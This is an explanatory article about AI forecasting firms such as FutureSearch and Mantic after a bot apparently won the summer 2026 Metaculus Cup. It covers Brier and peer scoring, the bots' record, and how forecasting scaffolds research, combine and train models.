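# AI forecasting firms and superforecasters after the 2026 Metaculus Cup

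## What did the AFP report say, and who are the people in it?

AI forecasting means using language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to estimate the probability of future events such as an election result or an interest-rate decision. Until recently the best forecasts came from people, especially superforecasters, a small group who ranked among the most accurate entrants in forecasting tournaments. A handful of startups now sell forecasts that software makes with little human help. One of them, FutureSearch, claims that its software has already surpassed human performance.

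In October 2026 the news agency AFP reported on these startups. Weeks earlier, an AI had won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The Cup is a seasonal contest in which people and AI systems forecast the same few dozen questions. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) had reported the win in September. In AFP's report, Dan Schwarz, cofounder and chief executive of FutureSearch, predicted that decision-making before 2030 will look like "Stone Age thinking". He also said that Tom Liptay, the firm's own superforecaster, expects AI to take his job.

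In the "Stone Age" remark, Schwarz is forecasting how people will look back on decisions made in the years up to 2030, including those that governments, companies and households are making now. It is not a prediction that human judgement will become obsolete in 2030. Schwarz is comparing today's methods with whatever decision-makers will have later, so the remark could be true even if people today decide as well as anyone could with the tools they have.

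Schwarz explained the thinking behind this in a long interview in mid-2026, available in edited form as The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here*. He argued that every decision contains a forecast of what will follow from each option, though most people never state it. He said that someone with a machine far better than the best humans at such "if I do this, then what?" questions would start to think about forecasting very differently. He also expects something that looks like superintelligence around 2031, so a 2030 cutoff falls just before the time when he thinks the world will change most.

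The prediction about Liptay has a different weakness because it comes second-hand from Schwarz, who runs the company that employs Liptay and sells the product that would replace him. Schwarz's account may still be accurate, and Liptay is better placed than almost anybody to judge the matter. But Liptay's own words, with a probability and a date attached, would be stronger evidence than his employer's account of what he expects.

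### FutureSearch, Schwarz and Liptay

Schwarz and Lawrence Phillips founded FutureSearch in 2023 on the premise that machines would eventually forecast better than humans. Schwarz says the firm built its first forecaster on Claude 2, an early model from the AI company Anthropic, before OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo. He recalls that Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, tried it at the time and "wasn't super impressed", and Schwarz doubts that anyone was.

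People did much of FutureSearch's early work. In 2024 the firm published an estimate of how OpenAI's revenue was split between consumers, businesses and developers, which it pieced together from leaks, rumours and dozens of figures. Schwarz believes it was the first correct breakdown. He calls this "nowcasting" because the unknown quantity was in the present, but it takes much the same skill as forecasting, since both require reasoning from incomplete evidence and keeping track of uncertainty. He says humans made the firm's forecasts about AI at first, then teams of humans and AI systems did, and now it is "much more just AI".

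Schwarz's public claims have changed just as quickly. According to The Futurists' *Machine Forecasting*, he held in July 2025 that humans and machines working together had overtaken humans alone, but that AI on its own still fell short. A year later he told his interviewers that FutureSearch now claimed AI had reached a superhuman level, and that the systems had begun to "scare and impress" the firm only in the previous six months. When they asked whether AI had also caught up with whole teams of expert forecasters, he said it seemed so to him, but he was not fully confident because nobody had yet run the right experiments.

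Alexander also changed his mind. In July 2026 FutureSearch let him try its system again, and in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) reported that AI forecasters had displaced every other topic at that year's prediction-market conference. By an "AI superforecaster" he means a model such as ChatGPT or Claude inside a scaffold, which is a program that leads the model through a long process of research and reasoning. The label is catchy but a little unfortunate, because a person becomes a superforecaster by beating other people over many questions, while software can be called one before it has beaten anyone. A buyer therefore can't tell from the label whether a product forecasts better than people do.

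Schwarz comes from software engineering. He studied symbolic systems at Stanford, then worked at Google on search and translation and at Waymo, the driverless-car company, according to FutureSearch's staff page. He also built the prediction market that Google still runs for its employees. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if some event happens. If a contract that pays one dollar trades at 70 cents, the traders together consider the event about 70% likely. Schwarz still thinks well of such markets, but he describes them as a way to coordinate human intelligence, and his interest has shifted to artificial intelligence.

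Between Google and FutureSearch, he was chief technology officer of Metaculus, the forecasting site that runs the Cup. FutureSearch, which now claims to outdo human forecasters, lists ten people on its staff page, six of whom previously worked at Metaculus.

Liptay is one of the six. He holds a doctorate in electrical engineering and computer science from MIT, and he earned the title of superforecaster in the Good Judgment Project, the research programme in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues first identified such people. He later became chief financial officer of Good Judgment Inc, the company that grew out of the project and sells superforecasters' work. He has also founded an investment fund. He was director of forecasting at Metaculus and now has the same title at FutureSearch. It is unclear from the title alone how much of his present job consists of producing probabilities,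 the part that software most obviously threatens.

FutureSearch's rivals include Mantic and Preseen. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists Mantic, which enters the Metaculus Cup as manticAI, alongside FutureSearch as a specialist startup. Preseen took third place in the spring 2026 Cup, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville is a forecaster who works with Preseen.

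### Forecasts that can turn out wrong

All these firms sell probability forecasts, which are numbers between 0 and 100% for questions with definite answers. An example is "There is a 70% chance that the Bank of England will cut its main rate before 1 July." Unlike "The central bank may well cut rates soon," this forecast has a deadline and an outcome that anybody can look up, so someone can rule on it after the deadline. Forecasters call this ruling the resolution of the question. They fix the criteria for it in advance because people who have made a forecast, or bet on one, have a reason to argue afterwards about what the words meant. Alexander complains that this kind of gaming is a constant nuisance on prediction markets.

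By that standard, the "Stone Age" remark is not yet a forecast, because it names no outcome that a neutral judge could check in 2035. Liptay's expectation comes closer, but someone would still have to decide what counts as AI taking his job. It's unclear, for example, whether it would count if FutureSearch kept him on to check the machine's work but stopped asking him for his own probabilities. When Schwarz showed his early forecaster to managers, he was shocked at how few could work out what to ask it, and he counts measuring the outcome among the most basic things people get stuck on.

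The practice of making forecasts specific enough to check owes much to Tetlock. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that in the 1980s Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts of the cold war disagreed fundamentally about how it was going and what would come next. They could not all be right, and nobody was checking. Tetlock published *Expert Political Judgment* in 2005. Flahavan, in *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level*, summarizes its finding that supposed experts predicted poorly and the most confident pundits did worst.

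Schwarz goes too far when he says that nobody was studying accuracy before Tetlock, in a field he puts at about fifteen years old. Meteorologists were scoring their own forecasts by 1950, and Tetlock's book is more than fifteen years old. A large public test of forecasters on world affairs did begin in 2011, when IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, set up a tournament on geopolitical questions. Tetlock's team entered it with thousands of volunteers as the Good Judgment Project. After each year the team picked out roughly the most accurate 2%, regardless of credentials, and called them superforecasters. Most of them stayed well ahead of the other volunteers in later years, which would be hard to explain by luck alone.

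### Calibration and the Brier score

A single probability is hard to prove wrong. If a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance and it doesn't happen, she may have been mistaken, or this may have been the one time in five she allowed for. You need a long record to tell the difference. She is well calibrated if about 80% of the events she gave an 80% chance happened, and her other probabilities match the outcomes in the same way.

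Forecasters need to be well calibrated, but calibration alone is easy to achieve. If half the events in a set of questions happen, someone who answers 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but gives her client no useful information. A useful forecaster also goes above 50% for events that will happen and below 50% for those that won't.

The usual measure that rewards both skills is the Brier score. For one question it is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

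Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)², or 0.64, if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster's overall score is the average over all her questions.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 |

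Squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Moving from 80% to 95% improves the score by less than 0.04 when the forecaster is right and worsens it by more than 0.26 when she is wrong. Squaring also means that she gets the best score on average by reporting what she really believes. If she believes an event has an 80% chance and reports 80%, her expected score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64, or 0.16. Rounding up to 100% gives a worse expected score of 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1, or 0.20. Hedging down to 60% also gives 0.20 (0.8 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.36).

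*AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in October 2025 superforecasters scored 0.081 on ForecastBench, which continually compares AI systems with superforecasters and the public, while OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 0.101. Both did far better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50% to everything. The superforecasters' squared error was about a fifth smaller than GPT-4.5's. A calibrated forecaster who was about 91% sure of every answer would score near the superforecasters, and one who was about 89% sure would score near GPT-4.5. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced that AI systems had probably caught up with skilled humans there, according to de Neufville.

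A Brier score is hard to interpret without knowing the questions. Anyone can get close to zero by forecasting that the sun will rise, and an excellent forecaster will look mediocre on elections that are too close to call. A startup that advertises a low score on questions it chose has therefore shown very little about its skill. A fair comparison requires two forecasters to answer the same questions at the same time.

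Metaculus is a website where anyone can register and post probabilities on public questions, from wars to technology, without staking money. It combines the individual answers into a "community prediction", which Schwarz describes as a slightly more sophisticated median. It also pays some people with strong records to forecast. These Pro Forecasters are a different group from Tetlock's superforecasters. AI systems, which Metaculus calls bots, take part under their own accounts. Metaculus ranks entrants by peer score, which measures how much better a forecast did than other entrants' forecasts on the same question, so nobody can rank higher just by picking easy questions.

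## What did an AI win in the Metaculus Cup?

An AI won the summer 2026 season of the Metaculus Cup. Hindustan Times reported the win in an article from The Economist. In July, Alexander found that Metaculus users gave a bot a 15% chance of winning that season, but a 95% chance of winning a season before 2030.

The Metaculus Cup is a small contest, though it made international news. Its questions concern events in the next few weeks or months, such as who will win Nepal's elections or whether the United States will attack Iran. In the autumn season, which runs from 28 August 2026 to 1 January 2027, Metaculus (2026) posts new questions each week and offers $5,000 in total prizes. The summer season had 676 entrants and about 60 questions, according to Eclibra's *Mantic обошла 676 суперпрогнозистов. Что это значит для прогнозов на 10 лет* (2026), a Russian-language article about the London startup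 Mantic.

Eclibra also names Mantic as the winner, which is probably right, but the evidence is weak. The article is credited to an AI agent, and its headline calls all 676 entrants superforecasters, though the text says only that professional forecasters were among them. De Neufville published a leaderboard from 20 August with a different bot, laertes, in first place on 661 points. Two people followed, benshindel on 621 and Hippopotamus_bartholomeus on 588, and then two more bots, cassi on 557 and Mantic's entry, manticAI, on 533. Bots held five of the top ten places.

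Both accounts can be true. The season was still going on 20 August, and Metaculus cannot score a question before it knows the outcome. Mantic needed to gain 128 points on laertes, and could have gained most of them on a single question. If Mantic had given an event a 90% chance all along and laertes had given it 30%, Mantic would have gained about 110 points on laertes when the event happened.

Mantic competes with FutureSearch, Schwarz's firm. Even if Mantic did win, Schwarz's claim that FutureSearch's software has surpassed human performance would need separate support.

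### How the peer score works

Points in the Cup are peer scores, and Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the rule for its tournaments.

Metaculus takes the probability you gave to whatever actually happened and computes its natural logarithm. The logarithm is 0 for a probability of 100% and drops further below 0 the less likely you thought the outcome. Metaculus does the same for every other entrant, averages their results, subtracts that average from yours and multiplies by 100:

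Peer score = 100 × (ln(your probability) − average of ln(each other entrant's probability))

Suppose everyone else says 60% and you say 80%. If the event happens, you gain 100 × ln(0.8/0.6), or about 29 points. If it doesn't, you lose about 69 points, because you gave that outcome a 20% chance and everyone else gave it 40%.

That forecast still gains points on average if you are right about the odds. If the event has an 80% chance, you gain 29 points four times out of five and lose 69 the fifth time, for an average gain of about 9. If the others were right and the chance was 60%, you would lose about 10 points on average. Because every score is a difference from other people's scores, the scores of all entrants on a question add up to zero.

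A logarithmic score penalizes overconfidence even more severely than the Brier score, which uses squared errors. Moving from 99% to 99.9% adds about one point if you are right and subtracts about 230 if you are wrong. Metaculus doesn't accept probabilities above 99.9% or below 0.1% on yes-or-no questions, so nobody can gain or lose more than 691 points on one.

Metaculus also averages your score over the time from the question's opening to its scheduled close. Your forecast stands until you change it, and you score zero for the time before your first forecast. If you forecast 80% only for the second half of that period, your gain of 29 points shrinks to 14 and your loss of 69 shrinks to 35.

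The period after an early resolution also counts as zero. Metaculus explains this with a question about whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030. That question can resolve early only as "yes", so without the rule, a forecaster could gain an advantage by predicting nearly 100% at the start and lowering the number later.

Finally, Metaculus adds up each entrant's scores across the tournament. Skipped questions add nothing, and some questions are weighted differently, usually because they are closely linked to others. Each entrant with a positive total gets a share of the prize money proportional to the square of that total, so a total twice as high pays four times as much. This encourages people to answer every question and to answer early.

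The contest therefore rewards both accuracy and diligence, and diligence can outweigh accuracy. If the right probability is 80% and everyone else forecasts 60%, a person who starts forecasting 80% halfway through the question earns 4.6 points on average. A bot with a less accurate forecast of 72% earns 7.5 if it forecasts from start to finish.

Starting early helps even more against weak opponents. Suppose ten other people have answered, nine saying 60% and one saying 2%, and the correct probability is 60%. If you also say 60%, you gain about 17 points on average, because the tenth forecaster loses so many. You don't need to know anything the majority doesn't, and you collect more of those points the longer your forecast stands.

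### The bots' record in earlier cups

In early 2025, the best bot in the Metaculus Cup, then called the Quarterly Cup, was a simple one that Metaculus had built on OpenAI's reasoning model o1. It came 25th against 617 people. Metaculus warned in its *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results* that finishing in the top 5% did not necessarily mean the bot was better than 95% of the entrants.

Mantic came eighth in the summer of 2025, the first time a bot had reached the top ten, and fourth in the autumn. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and Preseen came third. ManticAI and laertes also made the top ten, so at least three of the ten were bots.

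Metaculus kept entering its own bots during these seasons. They ran on general-purpose models (Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in spring 2026) and used a news-search service. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports their ranks among all entrants and among the people who answered more than three quarters of the questions.

| Cup | Best-placed bot | Metaculus's own bot, all entrants | Metaculus's own bot, committed entrants |
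|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Metaculus's o1 bot, 25th | 25th of 617 | – |
| Summer 2025 | Mantic, 8th | 37th of 551 | 37th of 51 |
| Autumn 2025 | Mantic, 4th | 23rd of 539 | 23rd of 42 |
| Spring 2026 | Preseen, 3rd | 33rd of 1,130 | 33rd of 54 |
| Summer 2026 | Probably Mantic, 1st | – | – |

The bot came 33rd out of 1,130 entrants, in the top 3%, but it was in the bottom half of the 54 people who answered most of the questions. It ranked 33rd on both lists because none of the thousand or so casual entrants finished above it. No casual entrants finished above Metaculus's bots in the previous two cups either.

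So the number of entrants is a poor measure of how hard a cup was to win. In those three seasons, only 5% to 9% of entrants answered most of the questions. If the summer of 2026 was similar, the winner had roughly 30 to 65 serious rivals, some of them bots. Several were among the best forecasters on Metaculus, so finishing ahead of them is still an achievement, though a much smaller one than beating 676 superforecasters would be.

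### How much first place proves

Sixty questions are too few to identify the best forecaster in a strong field. If the right probability on every question were 75%, and two equally good forecasters took turns saying 80% and 70%, luck alone would typically leave them about 180 points apart after 60 questions (the standard deviation of the gap). If their forecasts differed by five percentage points instead of ten, the gap would still typically be about 90 points. On 20 August, 128 points separated first place from fifth.

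The standings change a lot between tournaments. When Alexander compared the spring results with the summer leaderboard in July, only two of the people in the spring top ten, Ben Shindel and MarcosO, were in the top ten again. Preseen's bot had dropped from third to 40th. Alexander had called people and bots a statistical dead heat based on the spring result. The later change at the top of the table is too small to overturn that judgement by itself.

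Having more than one bot in the Cup also raises the chance that a bot wins. Metaculus runs a separate tournament for bots alongside each Cup, with $50,000 in prizes, and this summer's had 274 bots (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Not all of them enter the Cup, but many developers have a bot they could enter. If ten entrants are equally good and five of them are bots, some bot will win half the time, even though no bot is better than the best people. The chance is lower if the bots make similar mistakes, which is likely when many of them use the same few language models. Five bots with identical forecasts would amount to one entrant, with a one-in-six chance of winning.

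This is a reason not to read too much into the date of the first win, since once several bots were good enough to reach the top ten, one of them was likely to win before long. But bots could only become regular contenders by getting much better, and luck is a less plausible explanation for five bots finishing in the top ten than for one finishing first.

Coverage is a bigger problem than luck, because it favours the bots in every season. A bot can answer every question within minutes of its opening and revise its answers whenever news comes in. De Neufville says that Preseen's agent read Amharic election results in PDFs from Ethiopia's election board for one Cup question, and followed Vatican newsletters for another about the Pope's travels. A person could do the same, but few would for 60 questions over a whole season for a share of $5,000. De Neufville's work with Preseen might tempt him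 to make more of such results, but he considers them closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head contests.

Metaculus considered this trade-off when it designed its scores, and discussed ways of scoring forecasts that would not require frequent updates. It already has one alternative, the spot score, which counts only the forecast standing at a particular moment. A spot score would remove most of the reward for constant updating, but a bot would keep some advantage because it can do more research before that moment than a person has time for.

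Whether the advantage is unfair depends on what you want to know. A client who needs to monitor hundreds of questions should value a forecaster that never gets bored, and may not care whether it would lose to a superforecaster who spent a week on each one. The leaderboard is much less useful to a superforecaster who wants to know whether software has better judgement.

Bots can also copy the people they compete against. The Community Prediction, which combines everyone's forecasts, beats most of the individuals who contribute to it. In the summer of 2025 it finished five places above Mantic. In the early 2025 cup it beat a team of bots on 27 shared questions, though Metaculus considered that too few to test for significance. Because an entrant could do decently just by copying the crowd, Metaculus hides the Community Prediction for an initial period on many tournament questions. After that,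 both people and bots can copy it, but a bot can check it more often than a person would. A high place in the Cup therefore doesn't show that a bot could have forecast as well without human forecasters to learn from.

The best evidence of the bots' skill is that some of them keep finishing near the top. In four consecutive seasons, Mantic came eighth, fourth, somewhere in the top ten, and apparently first, after standing fifth in late August. If about 50 committed entrants were equally good, each would have a one in five chance of reaching the top ten in a given season, and about a one in 600 chance of doing it four times in a row. The odds are less extreme than that because Mantic was singled out in hindsight from several bots, but luck is still a poor explanation for four such seasons. Laertes has a shorter record, with a top-ten place in the spring and the lead in August.

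But a long run of good results can't show whether a bot has better judgement or just better coverage, because it has the same advantage in coverage every time. Testing judgement requires strong forecasters to answer the same questions as the bots. Metaculus ran such a test the same summer, with ten of its Pro Forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. Wilson reports that the Pros scored 0.26 points more per question, a difference well within the range of chance, and that four of the ten Pros individually beat every bot.

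## How does a forecasting system turn a question into a probability?

The scaffold in an AI forecaster has an ordinary language model read the question closely, search the web, write arguments for each side and make several separate estimates. The scaffold then combines the estimates into one probability. FutureSearch and Mantic have publicly described much of this process but keep parts secret. Preseen, whose product was still in closed testing in July 2026, has disclosed much less.

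### One forecast from start to finish

In July 2026 Alexander tried FutureSearch's system on a question about a new project by some Silicon Valley philanthropists to end respiratory infections such as the common cold. He asked how likely the rate of colds in the United States was to halve by 2040.

Within two minutes the system had launched three subagents (extra copies of a model, each with its own task) and read 16 websites. It was then researching whether a technical standard for air cleaning could spread to ordinary homes. After five minutes it gave a probability of 7% and cited 212 sources. The forecast cost $8 in credit.

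The written explanation listed four obstacles. More than 200 viruses cause colds, and 50 years of vaccine research have failed against them. Under the project's own plan, its products were at least five to seven years away, which left little time for trials, approval and mass use. People may not bother with a regular nasal spray for a mild illness, and refitting buildings to clean the air is expensive. The United States does not routinely count colds across the population, so it would be hard to show that they had fallen by half.

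A low probability makes sense when several things must all go right. Four independent conditions, each with an even chance, would all be met about 6% of the time. But the lack of data makes success harder to prove, which lowers the chance of a "yes" resolution without affecting how many colds people catch. A donor who wants to know whether the project will work should therefore put its chances somewhat above 7%. According to the explanation, the target is also extremely hard "without transformative AI acceleration", while Schwarz expects something like superintelligence around 2031. Nobody outside the firm can tell how much of the 7% comes from that possibility.

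Preseen's system gave a probability of 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, depending on how she interpreted the question's ambiguous wording. The similar figures suggest that the software reasons much as a skilled person would, although the forecasts may have relied on the same evidence. Nobody can check the answer before 2040.

### Reading the question

The system starts with the question, its deadline and its resolution criteria. FutureSearch's technical guide, *Forecast*, asks customers to copy the criteria word for word from the contest or market, because clauses that look like boilerplate often decide the outcome. It also recommends supplying the current market price, which probably improves the forecast but makes the result partly a copy of the crowd's opinion.

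Models can misread a question's criteria. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) includes the full working of an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6. The agent had to forecast whether Nigeria's university lecturers would declare a national strike of at least seven days, starting between 15 October and 31 December 2025. They had begun a two-week strike on 13 October, two days too early to count. Partway through its research, the agent wrote that this strike had met the condition for "yes", but it caught the mistake two steps later. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports repeated complaints from developers whose bots mistook open questions for settled ones and submitted near-certain forecasts without catching the error.

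### Searching for news and base rates

Next, the agent searches, reads, records what it finds and chooses what to look up next. The agents in Liptay's study could do this for up to ten rounds. A typical run took five or six minutes, in which the agent read 5 to 20 pages in full and skimmed 50 to 300 search snippets. This research gives the agent information about the current situation and, ideally, a base rate, meaning how often similar events have happened before. In an autumn 2025 survey of successful bot makers, 40% of those in the top 15 said they calculated base rates rigorously, compared with 7% in the bottom half.

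In the interview transcribed by The Transcript Desk, Schwarz said that research and reasoning about the present make up more than 80% of the work. He said FutureSearch's early forecasts mostly failed because the system had the current facts wrong.

Liptay and colleagues tested how much research matters by giving several models the same prepared summaries and stopping them from searching further. Claude Opus 4.6's Brier score worsened from 0.131 to 0.153, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's barely changed, from 0.143 to 0.141. Opus had forecast better when each model did its own research, so its advantage lay in finding information, while Gemini was better at judging the same evidence.

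A search can also miss an important fact. In October 2025, a Brazilian bill on recycling and waste had been on the lower house's agenda all year without a vote. The Opus agent ran 17 searches, mostly about the bill's number and procedural status, and gave the bill a 30% chance of passing by the end of the year. None of the searches mentioned COP30, the UN climate summit that Brazil was about to host, which gave the government a strong reason to pass the bill. The house approved it on 29 October.

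In a second run, the agent did find the summit but still forecast only 35%, because it gave more weight to the long record of delay. FutureSearch's stronger system forecast 70%. Base rates are a good starting point, but they mislead when the process that produced them has changed.

### Splitting the work and arguing both sides

FutureSearch has published a simple version of its method for finding trades on Kalshi, a US prediction market. Six agents research each question, covering the current state of affairs, base rates, the key factors, expert opinion, the case for "yes" and the case for "no". Three forecasting runs, one on Gemini and two on Claude Opus, then each use all the research to produce a probability. The final forecast is the median of the three. Each question costs about 60 cents.

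Earlier systems also argued both sides. *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, from the Center for AI Safety, describes a 2024 bot called FiveThirtyNine that listed reasons for and against an event, weighed them by strength, adjusted for the news media's preference for negative and sensational stories, and then checked the result for plausibility. Having models play different personalities has been less useful, with little or no improvement in small tests at Metaculus. A model has the same knowledge and the same gaps whichever personality it plays.

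Weighing the arguments is harder. In the Nigerian case, the agent found that the union's president had threatened that the next stage would have "no going back", but had also said the union would meet again before deciding. Its final reasoning included the threat but not the qualification, and it forecast 72%. FutureSearch's stronger system gave 30%, citing progress on five of the union's seven demands and the union's habit of giving the government several weeks' grace after suspending a warning strike. The union signed an agreement in December without calling another strike. Leaving out the qualification was a mistake regardless of the outcome, though a single outcome can't prove that 30% was the better forecast.

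Such mistakes explain only some of the bad results. Human experts reviewed 130 forecasts on which the Opus agent had scored worst, either outright or compared with the stronger system. They found serious reasoning errors in 24 of them.

Mantic handles the last step of reasoning differently. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, from March 2026, Mantic explains that its research agents prepare a summary and a separate model then describes the scenarios in which the event could happen. For each scenario, the model estimates when the event would occur and how much weight to give it. Mantic may not have won the summer Cup, since standings that FutureSearch published in November 2026 list laertes as the top entrant.

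Suppose the question is whether two countries will sign a treaty this year. The model might give 30% weight to a scenario in which the talks are nearly finished and a signing by December is 80% likely. It might give the other 70% to a scenario in which the talks have stalled and a signing is 10% likely. The forecast is then 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 31%. Since the model estimates how likely a signing is across a full range of dates, it can use the same estimate for any deadline, and a later deadline can never get a lower probability.

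### Combining the estimates

A model can give quite different answers to the same question. Liptay's team ran the Opus agent eight times on each of 200 hard questions, and for 38% of the questions, some of its forecasts were above 50% and others were below.

Averaging several runs reduces the error, for a simple mathematical reason:

Squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the forecasts

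If three runs give probabilities of 60%, 70% and 80% and the event happens, their squared errors are 0.16, 0.09 and 0.04, which average 0.097. The averaged forecast, 70%, has a squared error of 0.09. The difference is the variance of the forecasts, a measure of how far they spread around their average. The averaged forecast's squared error is therefore never higher than the average squared error of the runs, but averaging doesn't reduce the error if all the runs agree.

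Developers try to combine models that are accurate in different ways. Mantic's best mix of five forecasts contained two from a model it had trained and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok was the hardest to replace because its forecasts were good and different from the other models'. Gemini and GPT-5 made such similar predictions that combining them helped little. Mantic appears to have chosen and scored this mix on the same questions, so the mix would probably do slightly worse on new ones.

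Many forecasters average log-odds instead of probabilities. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

The log-odds of 60%, 70% and 80% are 0.41, 0.85 and 1.39, which average 0.88. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−L)) converts an average L back into a probability, in this case about 71%.

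A system can combine several runs by averaging their probabilities or their log-odds. The two methods give similar results for moderate probabilities but differ a lot near 0% and 100%. For example, a run at 50% and another at 99% average to about 75% in probabilities and 91% in log-odds. Averaging log-odds gives more weight to a run that has found decisive evidence, but also to one that has misread the question. Taking the median of several runs is safer against such mistakes.

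### Correcting for caution

An average of several forecasts can be too cautious. If three analysts each have a different piece of evidence that an event is likely, someone who saw all three pieces would be more confident than any of them. A common correction is to multiply the average log-odds by a number above one. For example, an average log-odds of 0.88 corresponds to a probability of 71%. Multiplying it by 1.5 gives 1.32, which raises the forecast to about 79%.

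Whether this helps depends on how often such events really happen. If an event's true chance is q and you report p, your expected Brier score is:

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first part of the expected score grows with the square of the forecast's distance from the true probability, and the forecaster can't change the second part. If the true probability was 71%, moving the forecast to 79% makes the expected score about 0.007 worse. The correction improves the expected score only if events that the system puts at 71% happen more than about 75% of the time.

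AI runs often use the same model and web pages, so their agreement may add no evidence. In that case, multiplying makes a shared mistake worse. It is safer to fit the multiplier to the system's past record, a method called Platt scaling. If the system has been overconfident, the fitted multiplier will be below one and pull forecasts towards 50%. Using forecasts from two early tournament seasons, Metaculus found that this kind of fitting improved its bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by an average of 0.016.

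Newer systems have much less miscalibration to correct. Part of a Brier score measures miscalibration, and perfect recalibration can improve the score by at most that amount. Liptay and colleagues put it at 0.005 for the Opus agent and 0.002 for FutureSearch's stronger system. A fixed multiplier of 1.5 would probably make such a system's forecasts worse.

Some systems also limit how low or high their forecasts can go. FutureSearch's guide gives limits of 3% and 97% for yes-or-no questions, though in July the firm's system gave Alexander a 1% forecast for a US–China treaty to slow AI. Such limits reduce the damage when a model is certain and wrong, but they also prevent forecasts from distinguishing a one-in-thirty risk from a one-in-a-thousand risk, which is a serious drawback for anyone worried about disasters.

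Finally, FutureSearch adjusts each new forecast using what it has learned from thousands of others. The firm reports that this improved all nine forecasting agents it tried, four of them by a statistically significant amount. FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* also reports that agents with more consistent forecasts tend to be more accurate.

But forecasts can be consistent and still all be wrong in the same way. Schwarz described building a forecasting model by hand from 33 smaller forecasts to predict when a US export control on Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable would end. Nearly every scenario assumed that Americans would get access back before foreigners did, but everyone got it back at the same time.

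FutureSearch says its stronger system relies mainly on repeated runs, forecasts on related questions, recalibration, asking a longer-range version of the question first, and correcting biases in the written reasoning, but it does not publish how it does these things. Schwarz says most of the firm's proprietary advantage lies in turning good research into a good forecast.

### Updating when news arrives

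The simplest way to update a forecast is to run the whole process again, but the number may then change without any news. In Liptay's repeated runs on hard questions, forecasts for the same question had a standard deviation of about eight percentage points. Two single runs would therefore typically differ by about 11 points even if nothing had happened in between. Averaging four runs each time would reduce that to about six. A customer who sees a probability rise from 40% to 46% overnight should look for a reason before acting on it.

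FutureSearch warns customers never to paste in numbers from a previous forecast, because the system treats them as established facts. The firm's consistency adjustment keeps repeated forecasts stable, which reduces noise but could also slow the system's response to real news.

Most tests collect only one forecast per question, so they can't measure updating. *FutureSim (2026)* instead replays the news in order and lets agents revise their forecasts on 330 questions that resolved between January and March 2026. An agent can read only articles published up to the simulated date and has to keep track of what it learned earlier.

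### Training on resolved questions

The methods so far work with an off-the-shelf model, but a developer can also train a model to forecast by rewarding it for accuracy on questions with known outcomes. Events after a model's training cutoff, the date when its training data end, can stand in for future events because those data don't cover them.

Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI lets anyone download and modify, on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will this event occur before this date?" For each question, the model made eight forecasts. The training program scored each forecast against the outcome and compared that score with the average of the eight. It then adjusted the model to make the reasoning behind the better forecasts more likely and the reasoning behind the worse ones less likely.

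The choice of reward affects whether a model learns to report the probability its evidence supports. Suppose that probability is 60%. If the reward depended only on being on the right side of 50%, forecasts of 60% and 99% would earn the same reward. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, the best answer would be 100%, with an expected penalty of 0.40 against 0.48 for answering 60%. With the Brier score, the expected penalty is lowest when the forecast equals the probability the evidence supports. The logarithmic score has the same property, but Mantic found training with the Brier score more stable, possibly because it limits the penalty for a single bad forecast.

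Training raised the model's score on a set of Metaculus questions from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. That put it slightly ahead of the best general models in the comparison, including Gemini 3 Pro. Without Mantic's research summaries and scenario tools, training added only about 3 points.

This test may be flawed because its questions date from spring 2025, while the training questions run until December 2025. The model had never seen the test questions, but later training material could have taught it something about how they turned out. This doesn't affect Mantic's good results in the Metaculus Cup up to autumn 2025, because it was using off-the-shelf models without further training at the time.

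Other groups have had similar results with smaller models. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) used prediction-market questions and news headlines to train a 14-billion-parameter model that matched or beat much larger ones. The quality of the questions limits how well this training works. In *Curating the Future*, researchers generated questions automatically from daily news. Training on the raw set made their models worse, and training helped only after they had carefully selected the questions.

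### Pastcasting and Bench to the Future

Developers need to know quickly whether a change has improved their system, but testing it in a live contest takes months. They can test it within hours by pastcasting, which means having the system forecast questions that have already resolved, using only information from before the outcome.

*Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) introduced FutureSearch's pastcasting test, which paired each of several hundred questions with a stored collection of web pages. The second edition has 1,417 questions from October 2025, and the third has 2,386 from spring 2026. When an agent searches, the system runs a live Google search, removes every page missing from its archive, and shows the agent only the stored versions of the rest.

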